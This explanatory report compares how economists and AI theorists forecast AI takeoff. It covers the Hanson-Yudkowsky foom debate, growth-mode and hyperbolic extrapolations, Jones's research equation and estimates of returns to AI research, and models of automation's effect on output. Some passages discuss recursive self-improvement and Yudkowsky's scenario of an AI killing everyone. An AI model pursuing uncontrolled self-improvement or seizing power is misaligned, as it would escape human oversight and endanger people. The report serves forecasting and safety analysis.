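# Are economists or AI theorists better placed to forecast AI takeoff?

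## The two ways of forecasting takeoff, and the 2008 debate

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the world. A table in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists forecasts of its effect on economic growth, which range from an extra 0.12 percentage points a year to total growth of 30 percent a year or more. Forecasters disagree about how fast takeoff will go, and they often have different events in mind. A capability takeoff is a rapid rise in what AI systems can do, whether or not the economy shows it. An economic takeoff is a rapid rise in the growth rate of output. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines the extreme case, explosive growth, as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product (the total output of the world economy), about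 ten times the recent rate.

Economists and AI theorists make most forecasts of AI takeoff. In this report, "economists" means forecasters who work from growth theory, productivity data and the history of earlier technologies. "AI theorists" means forecasters who work from how AI systems are built, how they improve and how they could affect their own development. Many forecasters use both approaches, so the labels describe methods better than people.

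The difference in method is close to the distinction that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew between inside and outside views. An inside view is a forecast based on the causal details of the case at hand, and an outside view is one based on how similar cases turned out. To predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping, someone could take the inside view by going through the list shop by shop and adding up the hours, or the outside view by checking when they finished in earlier years. Those earlier Christmases are the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. The outside view is usually more accurate for shopping, because people plan too optimistically. A debate in 2008 was really about whether it is also more accurate for an event like AI takeoff.

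Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued in a long series of blog posts over whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. By Hanson's account at the time, they agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

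### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world product going back two million years. He found that three periods of steady exponential growth, with fairly abrupt changes between them, described the data well. In 2008 he gave rounded figures in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in IEEE Spectrum magazine.

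| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

If another jump comes and resembles the last two, growth will speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, and an economy that doubles every 15 years will instead double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's published estimate was faster, at a week to a month. That is closer to his 1998 paper, in which his preferred fit gave an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years for the industrial mode and 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next. Past jumps are a much looser guide to when the next one would come. Judging by the number of doublings in the foraging and farming eras, it was already overdue in 2008, but judging by animal brains, which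 doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, it would come around 2075.

So Hanson, the economist in this debate, was forecasting growth far beyond the 30 percent that now counts as explosive, but he disagreed that it would start in one place. He argued that an economy has many parts that depend on each other, so even a very large gain in one improves the whole only a little. Radical nanotechnology, for instance, would lower the cost of the capital used in manufacturing, which came to less than a tenth of American output. He thought human labour was the only input scarce and widespread enough to matter, and it earned about two-thirds of all income in rich countries. Machines that could do most mental work as well as people would remove that scarcity, even if they never became cleverer than people. Factories could make them faster than families can raise workers, their cost would fall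 as fast as the cost of computing, and the growing use of computers would speed up improvements in computers. Hanson expected these machines to be emulations, software copies of scanned human brains, sold by many firms and used everywhere.

Hanson cited a historical case against the idea of a single project pulling far ahead. Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computer tools could help their makers build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, which gave it about as good a head start in self-improving technology as anyone has had. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He also thought that information leaked between competitors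 more easily with each transition, so the gains from farming and industry had spread more widely than those from earlier transitions.

### Yudkowsky's loop

Yudkowsky's argument concerned what happens when a system improves itself, and he thought Engelbart's mouse had almost nothing to do with that. If a labourer pushes a wheelbarrow at constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly. If the wheelbarrow's speed is instead proportional to the distance it has already covered, that distance grows exponentially. Evolution had improved human brains, and human brains had advanced science, but science had not redesigned the brains. An AI that spent much of its effort on its own design would feed its improvements back into the intelligence that produced them. Yudkowsky expected the resulting growth curve to be either flat, if each improvement led to too little further improvement, or close to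 vertical.

He acknowledged that this method could support a claim like "things should speed up here" but not a prediction that a doubling time would halve. He called it a weak inside view and reserved it for cases where the causes behind a trend are about to change. His example was Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend by thinking at human speed, so a forecaster who extends it into a period when minds a million times faster do the engineering ignores the change in its cause. He also pointed to the first self-copying molecule. Someone who had watched the universe for the billions of years before it, seeing nothing but stars and rocks, would have had no trend from which to predict life.

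That is why he distrusted Hanson's series. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* he called the problem "reference class tennis". One person groups AI with farming and industry, another groups it with religious prophecies of a new world, and each claims the authority of the outside view for a different answer. *Inside outside view* records his other objection, that the experiments supporting outside views used new cases very similar to the old ones. This year's Christmas shopping is far more like last year's than the invention of the internet is like the invention of agriculture.

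In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson replied that he had never claimed there was one true analogy. He argued that dozens of factors had risen and fallen in importance over the last few million years, yet overall growth had jumped suddenly and permanently only three times (he counted the arrival of humans as the first). A new factor, even one as striking as a mind that edits itself, was therefore unlikely to cause a fourth jump unless there was a special reason to think it would. He thought the place to look for such reasons was the economic literature on growth, because a large community had tested its concepts on real cases, whereas Yudkowsky had made up most of his own concepts and nobody had tested them.

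This is a fair demand to make of a new theory, but it shifts the burden of proof less than Hanson supposed, because economists tested those concepts on economies in which people did the inventing. The two men were arguing about whether the concepts carry over to machines that invent. Hanson also didn't rely heavily on his series. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be to see it break, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half, and he later called the three jumps a useful but weak guide.

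Hanson has kept to this position since. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* repeats the three growth modes with nearly the same doubling times. In a restatement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he predicts that some time in the next few centuries the economy will enter a transition lasting about a decade, after which it will double every few months or faster.

### Three outside views

The complaint about reference classes is easy to test within economics, because the record of output supports at least three extrapolations. The first extends the trend of the last century and a half, in which, as Davidson notes, output per person in the leading economies grew at a constant rate. On this extrapolation, growth continues at the same rate. The second is based on Hanson's modes, with steady growth until an abrupt jump. The third comes from David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020),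 which uses estimates of gross world product between 10,000 BCE and 2019.

Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model, in which the growth rate rises with output instead of staying constant as it does under exponential growth. If Y is output, the growth rate is a × Y^b, with b above zero. Each doubling of output then takes a fixed proportion less time than the one before, so the doubling times have a finite sum and output in the model becomes infinite at a definite date. Roodman added random shocks to represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and estimated that date from the data. The median estimate was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side.

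Roodman did not believe in infinite output, and he listed where his model fits poorly. Growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts from earlier history. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, which suggests that the industrial revolution was a real break rather than a fluctuation around a smooth curve. That lends some support to Hanson's picture. Roodman also recalled that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and found that it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote. Hanson had also tried a hyperbola in 1998. It reached infinity in 2004 and fitted his longer data series much worse than the exponential modes did, with an average error of 10 percent against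 less than 2.

Roodman concluded from the exercise that the world economy may be unstable, able to spike or collapse. He also had a theoretical reason to think so. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and makes one unit of output a year. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. Reinvestment also quadruples, adding four units to the two of each input, so each input triples over the next generation and output rises ninefold to 36. The familiar textbook models avoid this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate however much is spent on it. Growth theory therefore already allowed for a feedback loop roughly like Yudkowsky's, with the whole economy in place of his single machine.

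Roodman (2026) reached the same median year in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. He presents his own fit as the outside view. He describes the conventional forecast, that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less, as a reasonable inside view because it rests on reasons such as slowing population growth. Which forecast gets which label seems to depend on who is applying them.

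For the middle of this century, then, the historical record alone supports forecasts of two or three percent growth, the same growth until a sudden jump at an unknown date, or an explosion already under way. The forecasts differ mostly because forecasters start the data at different points and allow different curves. *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reproduces Kahneman's advice on choosing a reference class, which was to try more than one and do some more thinking if they disagree. Here they disagree widely, and the further thinking has to be about causes. Yudkowsky was right to that extent. But his objection doesn't support his own forecast, and he has also used historical comparisons. Those credited to him in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* include nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and the Wright brothers.

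### Christiano's definition, and what output can show

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who shared much of Hanson's gradualism but not his brain emulation scenario, proposed a measurable definition. He called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one takes 100 percent. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, which is a little under 3 percent a year. Christiano was therefore using "slow" in a technical sense, since 19 percent growth is far above what economists usually forecast. On the scale Nick Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence*, which AI Impacts quotes, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.

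Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the argument in writing and then debated it with him, in a transcript published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but denied that their effects would be proportionate. He gave the example of a nuclear pile. If each neutron produces 0.999 others on average, a chain that starts from one neutron dies out after about a thousand neutrons, but at 1.001 it can grow until something else stops it. He also pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment of humans but far less than a tenth of the impact. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science or building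 technology, whereas companies will select AI for usefulness at every step, so they should not leave such a large and easy improvement unused.

Yudkowsky also replied that he expected economic growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He argued that regulators, slow adoption and bureaucracy would keep earlier systems from raising GDP much. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he noted, and the remaining delay had little to do with technology. In his view, any AI smart enough to get around these obstacles could also end the world.

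The extinction in that forecast needs its own defence, but the point about measurement does not depend on it. As *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues, AI can advance gradually and still show up suddenly in GDP. Suppose AI produces 0.1 units of output against 100 from everything else, and its output grows tenfold every year while the rest stays constant. Total output rises by about 1 percent in the first year, 9 in the second, 82 in the third and 450 in the fourth. On Christiano's definition that is a fast takeoff, even though AI's own growth rate never changed. This is awkward for Yudkowsky too, because until the very end he predicts much the same growth figures as an economist who thinks AI will amount to little. Years of ordinary GDP data therefore cannot be evidence for either of them against the other.

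A takeoff forecast therefore has to answer two questions, which need different evidence. The first is whether AI research speeds itself up, which depends on how much further progress each improvement produces. Yudkowsky later recast his argument in those terms, as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", in a 2013 technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The second is what effect capable AI has on economic output, which depends on how soon firms adopt it and regulators allow it, and on what stays scarce once thinking is abundant.

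## Forecasting whether AI research speeds itself up

In 2023 Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, complained that after about twenty years of serious discussion nobody had a formal model of how advanced AI would lead to catastrophe. He argued that climate scientists and epidemiologists publish models, so their critics can examine the assumptions and test the results against data. Most writing on takeoff speed also lacked a formal model.

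A few models did exist. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes one that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Speed becomes infinite after four years. The model leaves out the fact that research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out. The main answer to Cowen's challenge came from AI theorists who accounted for this by borrowing an equation from an economist.

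### Jones's equation

Chad Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, published the equation in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas. In the AI version, A is software efficiency. If better algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with half the computing power (usually called compute), A has doubled. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a sense of the scale: better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. With L for research labour and k for a constant, the equation is:

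growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress gets as efficiency, A, rises. If the number of researchers stays fixed, growth slows as A rises because ideas get harder to find.

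Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently, if r = λ/β is above 1. This is the condition for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates without additional hardware.

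Even when AI does all of the research, progress can speed up or slow down, depending on λ and β. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.5, so the next doubling takes about 0.71 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 41 months in total. If the values of λ and β are swapped, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the last, so the first three take about 12, 17 and 24 months.

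Nobody expects infinite efficiency in month 41. Ord points out that improvements come in rounds, since someone has to design and train each new model before it can help with the next. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, so efficiency stays finite, though growth can still be faster than exponential. He also notes that A measures how efficiently AI labour runs, so the equation describes an explosion in the quantity of labour and leaves out any rise in its intelligence.

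Philosophers have also argued about diminishing returns. David Chalmers reasoned in 2010 that if people can build an AI more intelligent than themselves, it can build a still more intelligent one, and so on. His argument requires each gain in intelligence to bring at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. David Thorstad objected in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that research usually has diminishing returns. By the 2010s, for instance, keeping Moore's Law going took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is a good reason not to assume Chalmers's premise, but it doesn't show that progress would slow, because β already represents diminishing returns. While research effort on chips doubled about four times, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, which makes r nearly 5.

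### Estimates of r

Forecasters estimate r from past growth in research labour and efficiency. When both grow at steady rates, the extra labour must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. r is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour, or the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects earlier estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues; Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson; Davidson and Thomas Houlden; and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

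| Software studied | Estimate by | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several fields | Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 |

Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies wholly above 1.

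The data behind these figures are poor. According to Cunningham and colleagues, published estimates of how fast software efficiency grows range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the size of the models and on which improvements the researchers count. If research input triples every year, as they assume, efficiency growth of 2.5-fold a year gives an r of 0.8, and tenfold growth gives 2.1. Research input is also poorly measured, because estimates often rely on company headcounts that include non-researchers, and there are almost no public data on how much compute AI agents use for research.

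Tadepalli also doubts Jones's equation because it treats researchers as interchangeable. It implies that a company with enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore requires AI to get cheaper to run on the research tasks it can already do, and to learn new tasks quickly enough that the ones left to humans do not hold up the research. He estimates the pace of learning from the "time horizons" published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts.

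AI seems to be learning new tasks fast enough, with a return of 3.45 where 1 is needed. The doubtful condition is efficiency, at 1.07. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of draws, though he warns against reading that as a probability. His more useful finding is that efficiency growth drives the result. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

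### Davidson's models

Davidson has worked on several versions of this calculation, including *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which he published in 2023 while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In that model, bigger training runs and better algorithms let AI perform a growing share of tasks, including AI research, and the proceeds from that work pay for more chips. He defined takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He gave roughly even odds that takeoff would last less than three years.

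At Forethought, a research nonprofit, he studied software alone. He and Houlden estimated in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion had about a 60 percent chance of producing more than three years of AI progress in less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of producing more than ten. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 percent, against 65 percent for improvements in chip technology and 80 percent for the production of more chips. The two chip feedback loops are slower because they depend on factories.

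*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts such loops into one model. Davidson and Houlden wrote this National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper with two economists, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek. In the model, research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive, as when better chips speed up work on software, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Software can therefore contribute to an explosion even if its r is below 1. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors led within six years to a singularity, the formal limit at which growth becomes infinite.

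Not all economists emphasize the automation of research. In a review of the economics of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, whereas automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, used a different method for *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025. The forecasters set a series of milestones, from an AI that codes better than any human to superintelligence. For each gap between milestones, they estimated how long human researchers would take without AI help, then divided that time by how many times faster they expected AI to make the research. They estimated that humans would take about 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human researchers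 to one that far surpasses them. They expected AI to speed up research about 25 times at the start of that gap and 250 times at the end, which reduces the 19 years to about four months. They estimated that the whole path from superhuman coder to superintelligence would take about a year.

The best-known criticism, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, concerned a companion forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. In one version of that forecast, each doubling of AI's time horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before. The doublings then add up to a finite time, as in the example with r = 2, and starting from a far shorter horizon hardly changed the date. The main objection was that the forecasters had assumed a curve that guaranteed a rapid rise, with little evidence for its shape. The takeoff forecast has a similar weakness, since the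 19 years and the speed-ups were the forecasters' own judgements. But because the forecasters wrote their assumptions down, titotal could find the one that mattered, which is much of what Cowen had asked for.

In December 2025 the project replaced these methods with the AI Futures Model, which is closer to growth theory. In this model, coding labour and compute produce experiments, and neither can fully replace the other. The value of those experiments is then multiplied by "research taste", the skill of choosing which ones to run. After AI has automated the coding, the speed of takeoff depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. This is the same comparison that r makes, but with better judgement in place of more researchers.

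### Whether compute limits research

The simplest version of Jones's equation includes researchers but not equipment. AI researchers, however, need a great deal of compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements and the scarce one limits output. For example, if labour L and compute C have equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, research output is 2 / (1/L + 1/C), which is 1 when both inputs are 1. With compute fixed, ten times the labour raises output to 1.8, and even unlimited labour from AI researchers could not raise it above 2.

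The ceiling rises steeply with the elasticity, from 4 at 0.67 to 16 at 0.8, and disappears at 1 or above. Tadepalli notes that modellers of AI-driven growth usually choose values between 0.5 and 0.67, partly because of evidence on how capital and labour substitute for each other in the whole economy. If those values also held for labour and compute in AI research, a software intelligence explosion would stop almost as soon as it began.

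Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity inside AI companies, using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. The two inputs were good substitutes under one set of assumptions and almost perfect complements under another. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The two results differ on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If small experiments are informative enough, each one needs less compute as software improves, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them and the ceiling rises with A. This is the strongest reply to the compute objection, but it largely fails if researchers can only learn what they need from experiments near the size of the best models.

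Davidson has also argued that abundant AI researchers would get more out of each experiment by designing it better and stopping it sooner. In the NBER paper, Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. This finding addresses the problem of tasks that still need people, but it helps less if chips are in short supply.

Some algorithms, moreover, give large gains only in large training runs. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a technique raises efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If many past gains were of this kind, they came partly from growing compute, and an r estimated from them is too high for a world where compute has stopped growing. Davidson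 accepts this but thinks the effect is small, because he guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for compute to grow much. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

### Evidence from inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), one of the more detailed accounts so far, reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, points out that the same agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If research tasks are complements, the failures limit progress more than the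 successes speed it up.

These figures measure how much labour AI adds to research, but r depends on how much progress that labour produces. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive, after a 16-point rise in the index since early 2025. That is about 9 percent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated. On this evidence, the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though it was probably getting stronger.

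Anthropic's position below the 15 percent threshold depends on the assumption that software efficiency triples each year. With the tenfold estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and Anthropic would be above it based on the same survey.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities and that outsiders have usually overestimated the compute behind Claude models. Overestimating a model's compute leads to underestimating its software efficiency. If those errors have grown over time, the published growth rates for software efficiency are too low, and so are the estimates of r. But Kaplan also describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, as people who expect a compute bottleneck would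 predict.

The public record of capabilities offers only limited evidence on whether AI research is speeding itself up. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dates a 90 percent acceleration in its index to April 2024. Anthropic didn't release its coding agent, Claude Code, until February 2025, so agents of that kind cannot have caused the change. Epoch AI connects the acceleration with the rise of reasoning models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on much better access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR reports that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

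Economists can estimate r from two growth rates, and they have long studied how research gets harder and how scarce inputs limit what abundant ones can achieve. But the elasticities they usually use come from very different industries, where people did the research. AI theorists know better what the variables in these models represent in practice. They can judge whether a small experiment predicts the result of a large one, whether cheaper training also means cheaper AI researchers, and which tasks AI agents still get wrong. A few companies hold most of the facts that would settle these questions. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheap way to learn about one of them, by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

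## Forecasting what capable AI does to economic output

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts of AI's effect on output that appeared between March 2023 and September 2025. In twelve of them, AI adds less than 3 percentage points to annual growth. The other two, of 18 and 30 points, come from models in which machines end up doing all the work. So the forecasters disagree partly about AI itself and partly about how it will be used in the economy.

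### Acemoglu's estimate

The lowest forecast on the list comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who first circulated it in 2024. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) multiplied four numbers to estimate how much AI would add to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, and firms could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. The average saving in labour costs on those tasks is 27 percent, and labour accounts for about 57 percent of total costs. The product is a 0.7 percent increase in TFP after ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. A later draft of the paper gives an upper limit of 0.66 percent.

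The step from tasks to the whole economy uses Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving in one activity raises total productivity by that saving multiplied by the activity's share of spending. The theorem is sound for small changes, so the result depends on the inputs, which are easy to dispute. Acemoglu's 23 percent came from a study of computer vision. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own reading of the evidence into the same formula and got a median of 0.68 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate. An IMF forecast for Europe and one from the Penn Wharton Budget Model reuse his 23 percent, so the agreement among low forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks.

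Much more generous inputs still don't produce a takeoff. If AI affects 80 percent of tasks, firms automate 80 percent of those and the saving is 50 percent, TFP rises by about 18 percent over the decade, or 1.7 percent a year. Even if all three inputs were 100 percent, the formula would give 57 percent, or 4.6 percent a year. The formula leaves out feedback, so higher output doesn't fund more chips or research, and AI that does research doesn't improve AI. The forecaster also has to assume what AI will be able to do. Acemoglu's figure is a reasonable estimate of what the AI of 2024 would do if it changed little, but it isn't evidence that AI will change little.

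### Weak links

A different economic argument applies however capable AI becomes. William Baumol observed in the 1960s that when some activities become much more productive and others don't, the ones that lag take up a growing share of spending. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in Mozart's day, so its relative cost keeps rising. Overall growth depends more and more on the activities that improve least, which economists now call weak links.

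Computers are the standard example. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes an essay in which Chad Jones notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. American growth has stayed at about 2 percent a year since then.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how much a weak link matters. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, while the output of every other task stays the same. GDP rises by a factor of

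(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinite software would make the economy about 2 percent richer. Cognitive work is about a third of GDP by their reckoning. Infinite productivity there raises GDP by less than 20 percent if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer, by 50 percent if it is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its old level if it is 0.75. These are low estimates in one respect, because in practice many of the displaced workers would move to the remaining tasks and raise output there.

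Jones and Tonetti also used the model to account for past growth, and found that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most growth therefore came from moving tasks from people to machines. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth since then. The weak point is the data on which tasks machines had taken over and when, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT. They call this a heroic measurement. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

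They then simulated a future in which automation raises output, output funds research, and research leads to more automation. The results depend on how fast machines improve and on what happens to the last tasks done by humans.

| Last human tasks | Machines improve as in private business since 1950 | All machines improve as computers have |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over every task by some date | Growth explodes after 2100 | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
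| Human tasks dwindle but never quite vanish | Growth rises very slowly towards 19 percent | Income becomes infinite around 2060 |
| People always do 3 percent of tasks | Growth eventually falls to a low rate | Growth surges, then falls to a low rate |

In the private-business column, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the existing trend. In the computer column, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Jones later raised that figure to 13 percent in slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026).

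In the middle row, growth explodes if a measure of feedback, Φ, is above 1. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation:

Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.43 × a) / 3

Here a is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5 is the yearly percentage improvement in human labour, 3 is the economy's starting growth rate, and 1.43 is 1/(1−σ). In private business a has been about 1.7, which makes Φ almost exactly 1, while the computer industry's rate of about 4 makes it 2. An economy that automated at its historical pace would therefore be close to the threshold for an explosion. The estimate of that pace came from a chatbot. I'd be wary of treating the slow column as a forecast based on history.

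The three rows are also indistinguishable for the next 75 years in the private-business column. Past data on output can't show which row is right, because the rows differ only in whether machines will eventually do the last few percent of human work, which is a question about AI and robotics.

AI theorists object to the model on this point. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are highest. The model also has no separate stock of AI workers that could grow much faster than the human population. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) goes further, arguing that a low σ stops mattering much once the weak links are no longer human labour, and that robots that can do general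 physical work should arrive around 2030. On that view, growth reaches at least 30 percent by 2040.

The date for robots rests largely on extending the trend in AI's performance on cognitive tasks to physical ones, where the record is discouraging. Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since the American defence agency DARPA held a race for them in 2005. In 2016, he adds, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they are better paid, because reading scans is only part of their job. Jones thinks growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

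### Models that predict explosive growth

Growth theory does not rule out explosive growth. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones showed in 2019 that it is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, and that bottlenecks may prevent it otherwise. Trammell and Korinek give more weight to the automation of production.

If machines did all the work, the economy could keep growing without more workers, because machines can make more machines. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 percent of its output, that 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and that each unit of capital initially produces 0.4 units of output a year. Under full automation, capital would then grow at a steady 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. If better machines doubled the output from each unit of capital, capital would grow by 11 percent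 a year, and after a second doubling by 27 percent. While production still needs people, extra machines add less and less output because there are too few workers to go with them.

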